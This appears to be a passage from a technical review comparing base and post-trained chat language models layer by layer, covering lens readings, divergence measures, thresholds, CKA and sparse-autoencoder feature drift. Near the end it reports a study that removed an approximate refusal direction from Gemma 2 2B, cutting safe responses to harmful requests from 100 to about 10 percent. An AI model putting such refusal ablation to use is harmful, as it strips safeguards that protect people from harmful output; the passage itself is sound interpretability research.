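Each model now runs once over each sequence, and the lens converts every layer's hidden state at every reply position into a probability distribution over next tokens. Comparing the logit lens's distribution at the final layer with the model's actual output is a quick way to check the code.

The choice of unembedding matters more for some model pairs than for others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) broke the unembedding matrix into its main directions and scored the tokens that each one groups together. In Gemma-2-2B, all 30 scores differed by less than 0.003 between base and chat, and the groups of tokens stayed the same. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens of several directions changed from all punctuation and brackets in the base model to words in Turkish, Korean and English in the chat model. Either model's unembedding should therefore give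 nearly the same readings for the Gemma pair, but a researcher studying the Qwen pair would need to decode with both and report any disagreement.

Truncating the distributions to save storage can also distort the measurements. With a vocabulary the size of Gemma 4's, each layer gives about 262,000 probabilities at each position. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), a study of single models, kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer. When a token appeared in only one of the two lists being compared, the study set its missing probability to one in a billion. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 in the first distribution and 0.00001 in the second. It should add about 0.07 nats to the KL divergence, but it adds about 0.16 if the second list omits it. Computing the measures while the models run, and saving only the results, avoids this error.

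### The measures

The *convergence gap* at layer l is KL(p_l ‖ p_L), which measures how far the prediction at that layer is from the same model's final prediction, p_L. Zhou computes the gap for each model and subtracts the base model's from the chat model's. A model with a very confident final prediction tends to have a larger gap, because that prediction is far from any undecided one. Zhou therefore also compares only positions that match on three features of the final prediction: the probability of the top token, its lead over the second, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread.

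Two further measures from the same study describe a single model without comparing its layers to its final prediction. One adds up how much the prediction changes from each layer to the next. The other counts how often the top token changes in the remaining layers.

Comparing the two models with each other at the same layer takes a different measure. The usual choice is the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), which uses it in training a reasoning model, gives the definition as

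JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two models' distributions match and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The order of the models makes no difference, and a token to which one model gives almost no probability can't make the result arbitrarily large, as it can with KL divergence. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* because it is symmetric and bounded.

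*Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. It is easy to interpret but leaves out everything below first place. The *rank of a chosen token* keeps some of that information by tracking one token's place in each model's list from layer to layer. The token is often the one the chat model finally outputs. Lin and colleagues used such a rank on final predictions, calling a position unshifted if the chat model's token ranked first in the base model, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. Ranks reflect only the order of the tokens and not their exact probabilities, which helps when post-training has mainly sharpened the predictions. But a rank can also change because of a trivial difference in probability, as when two tokens at 0.31 and 0.30 swap places.

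The *divergence depth* turns any of these curves into one layer number:

divergence depth = the first layer l at which D_l > τ

Here D_l is the chosen measure of difference between the models at layer l, and τ is a threshold. If the models disagree briefly at layer 8, agree again at layer 9, and then differ from layer 25 through the final layer, this rule gives layer 8. Requiring the difference to last until the final layer would give layer 25.

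The same choice arises in studies of when a single model settles on its prediction. Chen and colleagues call a token settled at the first layer where its JS divergence from the final prediction falls to the threshold, even if it rises again later. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* requires the top token to match the final one from the settling layer onward. A criterion that must hold through all later layers is usually better for locating where two models diverge, because early lens readings are noisy enough to cross a low threshold by chance.

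### Three tokens, four layers

In an invented example, two models each have four layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The table lists the token probabilities in that order and the divergences in nats.

| Layer | Base model | Chat model | Convergence gap, base | Convergence gap, chat | JS between models | Top token, base / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0 | A / A |
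| 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | A / A |
| 4 (final) | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | A / C |

The chat model's convergence gap at layer 3 compares its layer-3 row with its own last row:

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.15) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.80) = 0.51

At layer 3, the average of the two models' distributions is (0.50, 0.275, 0.225). The base model is 0.054 nats from that average and the chat model is 0.042 nats from it. The JS divergence is half the sum of these distances, or about 0.05 nats.

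The models diverge at layer 3 with a JS divergence threshold of 0.01 nats, and at layer 4 with a threshold of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4 they never diverge, although their top-ranked tokens differ at the end. Measured by top-1 agreement, they diverge at layer 4. Measured by the rank of C, they diverge at layer 3, where C is third in the base model but has already risen to second in the chat model.

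With KL instead of JS, the result again depends on the order in which the models are compared. At layer 3, KL(base ‖ chat) is 0.17 nats and KL(chat ‖ base) is 0.23 nats. With a threshold of 0.2 nats, the models therefore diverge at layer 4 by the first measure and at layer 3 by the second.

The convergence gap doesn't track where the two models differ. The chat model's gap exceeds the base model's by 0.67 nats at layer 2, where the two predictions are identical, and by 0.45 at layer 3. At layer 4, where the models differ most, both gaps are zero by definition. The excess at layer 2 comes entirely from the models' different final predictions, because the prediction they share at that layer already leans toward the base model's final answer and away from the chat model's. Matching the models on final confidence would hardly help, since their top probabilities, 0.75 and 0.80, are already close.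 A larger convergence gap in the chat model therefore shows that its prediction has more left to change after that layer, not that the two models differ there.

### Choosing a threshold

The choice of threshold matters as much in real studies as in invented examples. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens that settle only in the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, using JS divergence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. (These must be in bits, since JS divergence in nats cannot reach 0.75.) At higher thresholds, fewer tokens counted as settling late. The study's main result, a link between late settling and correct answers, was weaker at 0.25 than at the other two thresholds. Changing where the late layers begin, from 80 to 95 percent of the way through the model, had less effect.

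*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture. A base model and its chat model share an architecture, so the same threshold can work for both. Comparing depths across model families is harder because the different thresholds alone could produce a gap of a few layers.

A sensible practice is to fix the threshold before looking at the results, publish the whole curve, and report the depth at two or three other thresholds. Zhou likewise treats thresholds as summaries of a curve and none of them as decisive. If the depth moves from layer 12 to layer 27 when the threshold doubles, the curve is rising gradually and no single layer describes it well.

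### From single positions to an average

The base and chat models differ little at most positions in a reply. In Lin and colleagues' test on 1,000 examples, the base model's top token matched the chat model's at 77.7 percent of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent. An average over all positions therefore mostly covers positions where the models agree. If the models are identical at nine positions and behave as in the table at the tenth, the average JS divergence at the last layer is 0.033 nats, below a threshold of 0.1 that the tenth position easily exceeds. Finding the divergence depth at each position, then reporting the spread of depths and the share of positions that never diverge, keeps the differences between positions visible.

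Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two models' final predictions falls as a reply goes on, so long replies add many positions with small differences. If one reply has 10 tokens with an average divergence of 0.30 nats and another has 490 tokens with an average of 0.01, pooling all the tokens gives 0.016 nats, while averaging within each reply first gives 0.155. Researchers therefore have to state whether their average describes a typical token or a typical reply.

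The two models tend to differ where the base model is uncertain. *Nudging* (2024), which used the same replay method, looked at positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5. These made up 11 percent of all positions but included more than 80 percent of those where post-training had clearly changed the prediction. Reporting confident and uncertain positions separately shows whether a late divergence occurs throughout the text or only at the few positions where the base model is uncertain. Some experiments use only the first position where the models' top tokens disagree, but Zhou warns against treating that token as average.

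Tokens from the same reply are not independent evidence, since one unusual prompt can affect hundreds of them. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhou draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this many times, and takes the range that holds 95 percent of the results. Treating half a million tokens as separate observations would make that range far too narrow. Zhou's second study combines several model families by averaging within each family first and then weighting the families equally, so that a pair with more usable positions doesn't dominate the result.

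## What paired lens readings have found

The largest set of paired lens readings comes from *The Convergence Gap*, in which Zhou compares six base models with their chat versions. In all six pairs, the chat model's decoded predictions stay far from its own final prediction until later layers than the base model's do. The published readings provide much less evidence on whether the two models in a pair agree with each other in the middle layers.

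### Six pairs and their curves

Zhou gave the base models plain prompts and the chat models prompts in their own templates, let each model write its replies, and decoded every layer. The main curves show the average convergence gap at each layer, measured with a tuned lens.

| Pair | Layers | Token positions, base | Token positions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 1,273,606 | 810,347 |
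| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 517,579 | 499,240 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 482,319 | 636,979 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 1,380,081 | 501,093 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 370,171 | 166,698 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 184,658 | 163,877 |

The curves draw on about 4.2 million positions for the base models and 2.8 million for the chat models, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The main concern is that the base and chat measurements differ in something besides post-training.

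The chat curves are higher through much of the stack, not only in the layers just before the output. A late change in the chat model can be enough to raise its curve at all the earlier layers, so the higher curves don't mean that post-training changed the predictions at most depths.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite differs from the other models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the weights process each token, and its chat version had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, according to the project's GitHub page, *First-Divergence Factorial Diffing for Post-Trained Language Models* (yifan1207, Zhou's account). The chat version still settles later than the base version, as in the other pairs, so supervised fine-tuning may be enough to produce the effect, though one pair is weak evidence.

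### Confident final predictions

If post-training makes a model's final predictions more confident, that alone will widen the gap between them and a middle layer's predictions. For example, if a middle layer gives "yes" and "no" even odds and the final prediction is 0.9 to 0.1, the gap is 0.51 nats. If the final prediction is 0.99 to 0.01, the gap is 1.61 nats, although the middle layer's prediction is the same.

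Differences in final confidence don't explain away the chat models' larger gap in the late layers. When Zhou compared only positions with matching final confidence and entropy, the chat models' gap was still larger than the base models' by 0.425 nats with the logit lens (95 percent interval 0.356 to 0.493) and by 0.762 nats with the tuned lens (0.709 to 0.814). The matching kept at least 79.6 percent of the positions and left very small average differences in the matched features, at most 0.057 standard deviations.

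Matching still doesn't control for which tokens the two final predictions favor. The tuned lens also gives the larger figure, which is odd because it is trained to reduce this divergence. The excess can grow only if the lens reduces the base models' divergence by more than the chat models'. One possible cause is that translators trained on ordinary prose decode states from chat-formatted text less accurately. The logit lens figure of 0.425 is safer because that lens has no training that could favor one model, although it has biases of its own.

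### Measures without an endpoint

Zhou computed the two measures that leave out the final prediction on identical token histories, and both differed in the same direction. The chat models' predictions moved more between adjacent layers, with a JS divergence 0.052 higher (0.048 to 0.057). Their top token also changed 0.203 more times per position in the remaining layers (0.190 to 0.215), or about one extra change for every five positions.

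The second figure is easier to interpret. At a fair number of positions, some other token still ranked first in the late layers, so post-training did more than sharpen a choice the model had already made.

These checks, however, still partly depend on the final prediction. A chat model that ends on an unexpected token will tend to score higher on both, because its prediction has to change more across the layers. The checks do rule out the simplest artifact, a large KL divergence caused only by a very sharp final distribution, but they can't distinguish a chat model whose prediction stays unsettled throughout the late layers from one that makes a single large correction.

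### The template and the author of the text

The main curves also include the effects of the chat template and the different replies the two models write. Zhou separated these effects by replaying fixed replies. The table gives the late-layer results under the logit lens, in nats with 95 percent intervals. Four pairs, all with ordinary dense layers, had complete replays of chat-written replies.

| Who wrote the reply | Matched on final prediction? | Chat with template minus base | Chat without template minus base | Effect of the template |
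|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | No | +1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | +0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | +0.632 (0.611 to 0.654) |
| Chat model | Yes | +0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) | +0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) | +0.357 (0.306 to 0.411) |
| Base model | No | +0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | +0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | +0.181 (−0.105 to 0.467) |
| Base model | Yes | +0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) | +0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) | −0.106 (−0.274 to 0.111) |

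On replies that the chat model wrote, the chat model still settles later than the base model when the template is removed and both receive exactly the same tokens. Removing the template reduces the excess of the chat model's gap over the base model's from 1.181 to 0.549 nats, so the template accounts for about half of the excess. Matching on the final prediction raises the template's share to about two thirds. With the template removed and final predictions matched, the excess is 0.202 nats, roughly a sixth of the original figure.

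On replies that the base model wrote, the effect nearly disappears once the final predictions are matched. With the template, the excess is 0.025 nats, and its interval extends well below and well above zero. Without the template, the excess is 0.012 nats, and the interval is narrow. Its upper end, 0.064, is far below the 0.202 found on chat-written replies, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of text.

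Zhou treats the base-written replays only as weak support because the matching worked less well there. The matched features still differed by up to 0.155 standard deviations, more than the limit Zhou had set in advance. That is a fair reason not to rely on the matched figure of 0.025. But the unmatched +0.610 in the row above it doesn't control for differences in confidence at all, so it is weak evidence too. The body of the paper mentions that the base-written replay has the same sign, but the matched figures near zero appear only in an appendix.

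The most natural reading is that chat models settle on a prediction in later layers mainly when the text resembles an assistant's reply, and perhaps hardly at all when it is text a base model would write. Later settling would then depend on both the model and the kind of text. Running both models on text that neither wrote would be a better test, and the existing method would be enough to do it.

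### Later settling and agreement in the middle layers

Nearly all of these numbers start from a comparison between a model's intermediate predictions and its own final prediction. They show at which layer each model approaches its final prediction, but not where the two models diverge.

In the invented three-token example, the difference in convergence gap was large at a layer where the two models' predictions were identical. The difference can also be zero at a layer where their predictions differ. Suppose that at layer 20 the base model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and ends at 0.9 and 0.1. The chat model gives them 0.3 and 0.7 and ends at 0.1 and 0.9. Each model is 0.15 nats from its own final prediction, so the difference in convergence gap is zero, even though the base model favors "yes" and the chat model favors "no" both at layer 20 and at the end.

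A curve of the divergence between the base and chat readings at each layer, on the same text, would settle the matter. Zhou's methods section describes the endpoint-free checks as comparing the two models' distributions at the same layer, but the two statistics in the results track movement from layer to layer within each model. The same-layer experiment does seem to exist. The project index by yifan1207 lists a "direct same-layer JS" replay on fixed histories, described as avoiding any dependence on the models' final predictions, but gives no values for it. The same page calls the divergence from a model's own final prediction "endpoint-relative" and now treats it as context for other results.

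The best-known paired readings are consistent with base and chat models diverging either only in the late layers or from the middle layers onward. The Jacobian-lens comparison on Claude did compare both models at the same layers and found differences well before the final layers, though only on small sets of prompts.

The index by yifan1207 also reports that post-training concentrated its weight changes in particular layers in Gemma but spread them evenly across the layers in the other model families. Late settling can therefore occur even when training changed the early layers too. Testing what the late layers contribute requires swapping layers between the models, which Zhou also did.

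### Fifty models under the logit lens

Outside Zhou's work, the broadest layer-by-layer evidence is about families of models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to 50 widely downloaded models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, the revised version of their study of model trajectories. They estimated the divergence between two layers' readings, in bits per byte, from how the log-probabilities from those readings differed across 10,000 texts.

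In models of the same type, the decoded predictions made their large jumps at similar depths. The families look quite different from one another. In the earlier version of the study, Kishino and colleagues gave values for three 32-layer base models.

| Model | Layers 1 to 2 | Layers 16 to 17 | Layers 31 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

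The Llama 3 model makes a very large jump in the middle of the network, while the Mistral model makes a larger jump at the end than in the middle. To compare profiles within a family, Kishino and colleagues took the ten most downloaded 32-layer models from each family. Most of each ten must be fine-tuned versions, since each family has only a few base models of that size. Fine-tuning evidently preserves the profile's broad shape, as expected if a chat model keeps most of its base model's processing.

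The comparison is too coarse to show more than that. Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between the final outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The median step from one layer to the next was 3.0, more than seven times as large. On a curve that jumps by 22 in the middle, a difference of 0.40 between two models would be invisible. These profiles also compare each model only with itself, layer by layer, so they have the same limitation as the convergence gap. The study also places all the layers of all the models on a single map, where models of one type follow similar paths. But the map reduces 10,000 dimensions to two, so small distances on it are unreliable.

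Kishino and colleagues warn that the logit lens is very noisy in the shallow layers. Related models can produce the same noise there, so the similarity between their early layers is the least informative part of the profiles.

The study is more useful for judging the size of the final difference. Two randomly chosen models of the same type differed by a median of 0.95 bits per byte, and two models of any type by 2.2. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, changed its output by 0.44, slightly more than the median fine-tuning did. On general text, then, a chat model usually stays close to its base even at the last layer. But in the earlier version, Kishino and colleagues report a mean of 1.5 against the median of 0.40, so a few fine-tuned models had moved much farther. Because the difference is usually small, averaging over general text is a poor way to find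 the layer where the models diverge.

### Answer letters in Llama 3 8B and its chat version

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens on five models: Llama-3-8B, its chat version Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Vicuna 13B and two Mistral chat models. They used lenses that Belrose and colleagues had trained for the Llama models and Vicuna, and trained their own two for the Mistral models.

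The study tested whether a model processes questions differently when it will answer them incorrectly. It used 11 multiple-choice datasets and ended each prompt with "Answer: [", so that the next token should be a letter. At every layer, it kept only the scores of the possible letters, converted them to probabilities, and tracked the probability of the letter that the model finally chose.

In all five models, the eventual answer rose abruptly over a few layers and then stayed ahead. Right and wrong answers rose at the same layers, though wrong ones ended up with lower probabilities. Kim and colleagues also recorded the *prediction depth*, the layer from which the top letter no longer changes. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late averages 0.26 for the base model and 0.23 for the chat model over the 17 test sets in their results.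 Post-training made almost no difference to this average. Results for single datasets vary more. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.48 for the base model and 0.21 for the chat model.

Kim and colleagues studied a real base and chat pair, independently of Zhou's work. But they compared right answers with wrong ones inside each model, and didn't test how many layers separate the base model's rise from the chat model's. They also dropped questions that a model didn't answer with a letter. This often left very different numbers of questions for the two models, so the two averages don't cover the same questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 4,935 remained for the base model and 2,241 for the chat model.

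Zhou's result could still hold even if the two models settled on their letters at the same depth. For example, at one layer the chat model might give the letter A 0.18, B 0.02 and all other tokens together 0.80. At the last layer it might give A 0.891, B 0.099 and everything else 0.01. Among the letters alone, A has 90 percent at both layers, so the answer looks settled. But if the other tokens are counted as one, the convergence gap is 3.2 nats, because the earlier layer still gives most of the probability to tokens other than the letters. The choice of answer and the format of the reply may settle at different depths, and the letter-only measure captures only the first.

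### A null result for reasoning models

An independent comparison, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found no significant difference in effective depth between the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and their base models. Effective depth is roughly the share of a model's layers that it puts to substantial use. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models had extra training on long written-out reasoning. The logit lens and four other methods, such as skipping layers and measuring the damage, all gave the same result.

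This counts against any claim that all post-training delays a model's predictions. It doesn't flatly contradict Zhou, who studied ordinary chat models and measured a continuous distance in nats. A shift of 0.2 or 0.4 nats in the late layers might leave the effective depth unchanged. Effective depth also hardly changed between easy and hard tasks, which could mean that models use the same depth for every task, or that the measure is too coarse to detect small changes. A convergence-gap curve for the same reasoning models would help to decide between these explanations.

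### How much rests on one preprint

The claim that chat models settle later depends almost entirely on one single-author preprint. Zhou tested six pairs of models with about 4 to 16 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025 and far smaller than today's leading models. The independent studies use other measures, and none of them repeats the convergence-gap comparison. Zhou's second study includes a pair with 32 billion parameters, but it has no lens curves. It instead swaps parts between the two models and measures the effect on the output, using much of the same code as the first study.

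Within those six pairs, the basic finding is fairly solid for chat-written replies, where it held up under both lenses, with matching, and with a fixed history. I put much less weight on its size, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 nats depending on the controls, and even less on its extension to other kinds of text. Zhou has published summary files from which anyone can recompute the reported figures on an ordinary computer, but checking the readings themselves requires rerunning the models on several GPUs.

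## What direct comparison of activations shows

Lens readings are unreliable in the early layers, and at every layer they depend on a readout that post-training may have changed. Comparing activations directly avoids both problems. Researchers run the base and chat models on the same text and measure the distance between their residual-stream vectors at the same layer and position, without turning either one into a prediction. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) decoded the layers of the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B directly and found that the first 50 or so predicted fewer than 5 percent of next tokens correctly. Comparing two models' predictions at those layers would mostly compare noise, but their vectors are still worth comparing.

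Most direct comparisons find that base and chat models' activations stay very similar through the middle of the network and differ most near the end. Several also find small differences in the middle layers that greatly affect the output, so a similarity score alone can't show which differences matter.

### What each measure compares

The simplest measure is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

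cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. It is suitable for comparing a base model with its chat model because the chat model inherits the base model's coordinates. But a few very large coordinates can dominate it. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first coordinates match. Belrose and colleagues found two huge coordinates in Pythia 12B, so this problem occurs in real models.

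*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how two models arrange a set of texts. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector from every text's vector, then take the dot product of every pair. They then check how closely the two resulting tables agree. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same except for rotation and scaling. If post-training adds the same vector to every text's state, CKA doesn't change, because subtracting the average removes that vector.

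*Nearest-neighbor overlap* keeps even less detail. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, take 2,048 texts and record a layer's state at the last token of each. For each text, they find the ten other texts with the most similar states, then count how many of those are also among the ten most similar in a layer of another model. Two random sets of ten would overlap by about 0.5 percent on average.

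A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called *features*, from a large learned dictionary. A feature often responds to a recognizable concept, such as Python programming. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that have 65,536 features and use 100 at a time. If an autoencoder trained on the base model also rebuilds the chat model's activations well, the base model's features can describe most of what those activations contain. The two models' states may still differ, because the autoencoder could rebuild two very different states perfectly by using different features for each.

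### Similar on web text, different on instructions

Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma 2 9B with its chat version. On web text, corresponding layers of the two models had similar nearest neighbors at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, these neighbors overlapped much less in the later layers. The difference in later layers therefore depends on the text as well as the model. Zhou's convergence gap also nearly disappeared on replies written by the base model once final predictions were matched.

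Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, while the early layers parse the input, which both models must do. Alternatively, the developers may have trained only the later layers. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations. It also covers only the last token of each prompt, where the chat model is about to answer and the base model may continue the instruction. The models' tasks probably differ more there than at most other positions.

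High overlap in the early layers is weak evidence that post-training left them unchanged, because even unrelated models can overlap. For one web text, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbors, though different companies trained the two models. Many of these neighboring texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. On strings of random characters, early and late layers of different models overlapped because they grouped the strings by their last few characters.

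Zhao and colleagues compared base models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the results exclude the effects of preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell over the last eighth of the network to about 0.94, which is still high. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and jumped to more than 12 in the last five layers. This jump overstates the divergence, because the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the vectors, and both models' activations become much larger near the end.

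An earlier study, *Layer by Layer* (2024), used CKA to compare an instruction-tuned Llama 2 with control models, each fine-tuned on a single task, and divided the layers into three zones. It calls layers 1 to 9 "shared" because their representations were similar across tasks; the term does not refer to similarity between base and chat models. In layers 10 to 15, the transition zone, the instruction-tuned model became highly similar to all the control models. The remaining layers refined these task-specific representations. On translation and other tasks that the original Llama 2 encoded poorly, the similarity remained high through layer 32.

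In that model, task-specific representations were already present in the first half of the network. But every model in the comparison had some fine-tuning, so the zones don't show where the instruction-tuned model differs from its base model.

### Why the difference should grow with depth

A late rise in the distance between two models' activations is expected even if post-training changed every layer equally. Let δ_l be the chat model's state minus the base model's state at layer l. Each layer adds its update F_l to the stream, so subtracting the base model's equation from the chat model's gives

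δ_{l+1} = δ_l + new_l + reaction_l

new_l = F_l^chat(h_l^chat) − F_l^base(h_l^chat)

reaction_l = F_l^base(h_l^chat) − F_l^base(h_l^base)

The *new* term is the difference in output between the two versions of the layer when both get the same input. The *reaction* term is the change in the base layer's output caused by differences that earlier layers made to its input. The notation leaves out the differences that attention brings in from earlier positions. If the two models start with nearly the same embeddings, δ at any layer is roughly the sum of all the new and reaction terms before it.

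Suppose each layer contributes a difference of length 0.1. If the contributions all point the same way, the distance after 32 layers is 3.2. If they are perpendicular to one another, the distance is 0.1 × √32, or about 0.57. In both cases the distance is greatest at the end, although every layer contributed equally. The distance can shrink only where later contributions cancel earlier ones.

Cosine similarity and CKA don't depend on the overall scale of the vectors, so what matters is how large the difference between the models is relative to the residual stream, which also grows. Ignoring the embedding, suppose that each layer of the base model adds an update of length 1 perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that the state has length √l after l layers. Suppose also that each of the chat model's updates differs from the base model's by a vector of length 0.1, perpendicular to the base model's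 state. If these differences are perpendicular to one another, their total length is 0.1 × √l, which is a tenth of the state's length at every layer, and cosine similarity stays at about 0.995. If they all point the same way, their total grows from a tenth of the state's length at layer 1 to 57 percent of it by layer 32, and cosine similarity falls to 0.87.

Accumulation alone is therefore not enough to lower cosine similarity or CKA. For either to fall, the contributions must reinforce one another, the reactions must grow, or the weights must change more in the late layers. The sharp drop in OLMo 2 32B after layer 56 suggests that at least one of these happens, but it does not show which.

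One plausible reason that later layers change more is that they often receive larger corrections, which training computes at the output and passes backward. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B on a separate dataset, the change in the attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested how much of the late rise comes from such uneven updates. Billa fine-tuned 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in 240 runs, and measured their activations on 290 fixed texts at seven depths before and after training. One measure was the *Procrustes distance*, the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to about 1.41. Billa then fitted a line to the seven distances, with depth scaled from 0 to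 1. The line sloped upward toward the output in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training.

In an *equal-step control*, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same fraction, 0.1%. The table gives the slopes for further training on next-token prediction, the objective closest to supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
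|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen 350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Under equal steps, the slope became steeper in OPT and GPT-2, so larger late updates can't be the only cause. In Pythia, the slope disappeared. OPT and GPT-2 are sequential models, which run attention first and pass its result to the rest of the layer, while Pythia and CodeGen run the two parts in parallel. Among these small models, the slope remained under equal steps more often in the sequential ones, but the training objective also mattered. CodeGen kept an upward slope on next-token prediction, and OPT and GPT-2 both lost theirs on one of the other objectives. The pattern did not hold in the larger models that Billa tested on next-token prediction, where the equal-step slope was 0.099 for OPT 1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia 1.4B.

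Billa takes a surviving slope as a sign of structure in the representations. Accumulation is a simpler possible explanation, because equal changes at every layer still add up and affect the later layers. Accumulation could also produce the flat result for the small Pythia model, since perpendicular differences need not grow relative to the hidden state.

None of the 240 runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the 189 out of 190 result is strong evidence about fine-tuning in general but only indirect evidence about chat models. The shape of the rise also varies widely, with the final layer accounting for 98 percent of the total CKA change in GPT-2 but 47 percent in Pythia. It is worth checking whether the software returns the last hidden state before or after final normalization, since a mismatch with the other layers could by itself produce a jump at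 the final layer.

### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues found no late rise in divergence at the depths they tested. They compared six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their chat versions, at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. Using identical web text, they measured the share of tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share across models was 13.0 percent at the early layer, 17.1 percent at the middle layer and 12.7 percent at the late layer.

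These figures are consistent with the late drop in OLMo 2, because they come from a layer at 75 percent depth, well before the drop. They were also measured on web text, where Wolfram and Schein found little difference at any depth. The cutoff of 0.9 is also demanding. A difference perpendicular to the base state has to be almost half as long as that state before cosine similarity falls below 0.9, so there could still be sizable differences on the other 83 to 87 percent of tokens.

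The base models' autoencoders still worked well on the chat models. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variation the autoencoders left unexplained by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen2.5 pairs showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data. That fits the earlier finding that Qwen2.5 base models already answer questions without a template.

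At the tokens where the two models' states differed most, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat state with 0.3 to 0.7 times the error of substituting the base state for it. But only about 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either state were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this change in active features *feature drift*. In their view, fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond in new contexts and adds few new ones.

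Galichin and colleagues tested the idea on refusals, using a layer a little past the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They picked the 64 base-autoencoder features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and built an approximate refusal direction from them. Although its cosine similarity with the real direction was only 0.51, removing it from the chat model's states cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as removing the real direction did. Features picked in the same way from the base model's activations cut the share only to about 70 percent, and just five of them were among the chat model's 64. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since only the chat model's prompts used a chat template.

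### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared particular functions inside the two models instead of overall similarity. Some hardly changed.

To study factual knowledge, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Repeating this at every layer and position produced a map of the states that carry the fact. On seven datasets, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. These correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps.

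When the researchers copied hidden states between the models, states from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but states from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training evidently kept the old representations usable and added some that the base model can't use. The map of where a fact has its effect can therefore stay the same even when the representations there change.

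Chat training also preserved the direction that separates true statements from false ones. A classifier built from the base model's states scored within 4 percentage points of one built from the chat model's states on all six test sets. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction to the chat model's states changed the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as adding its own.
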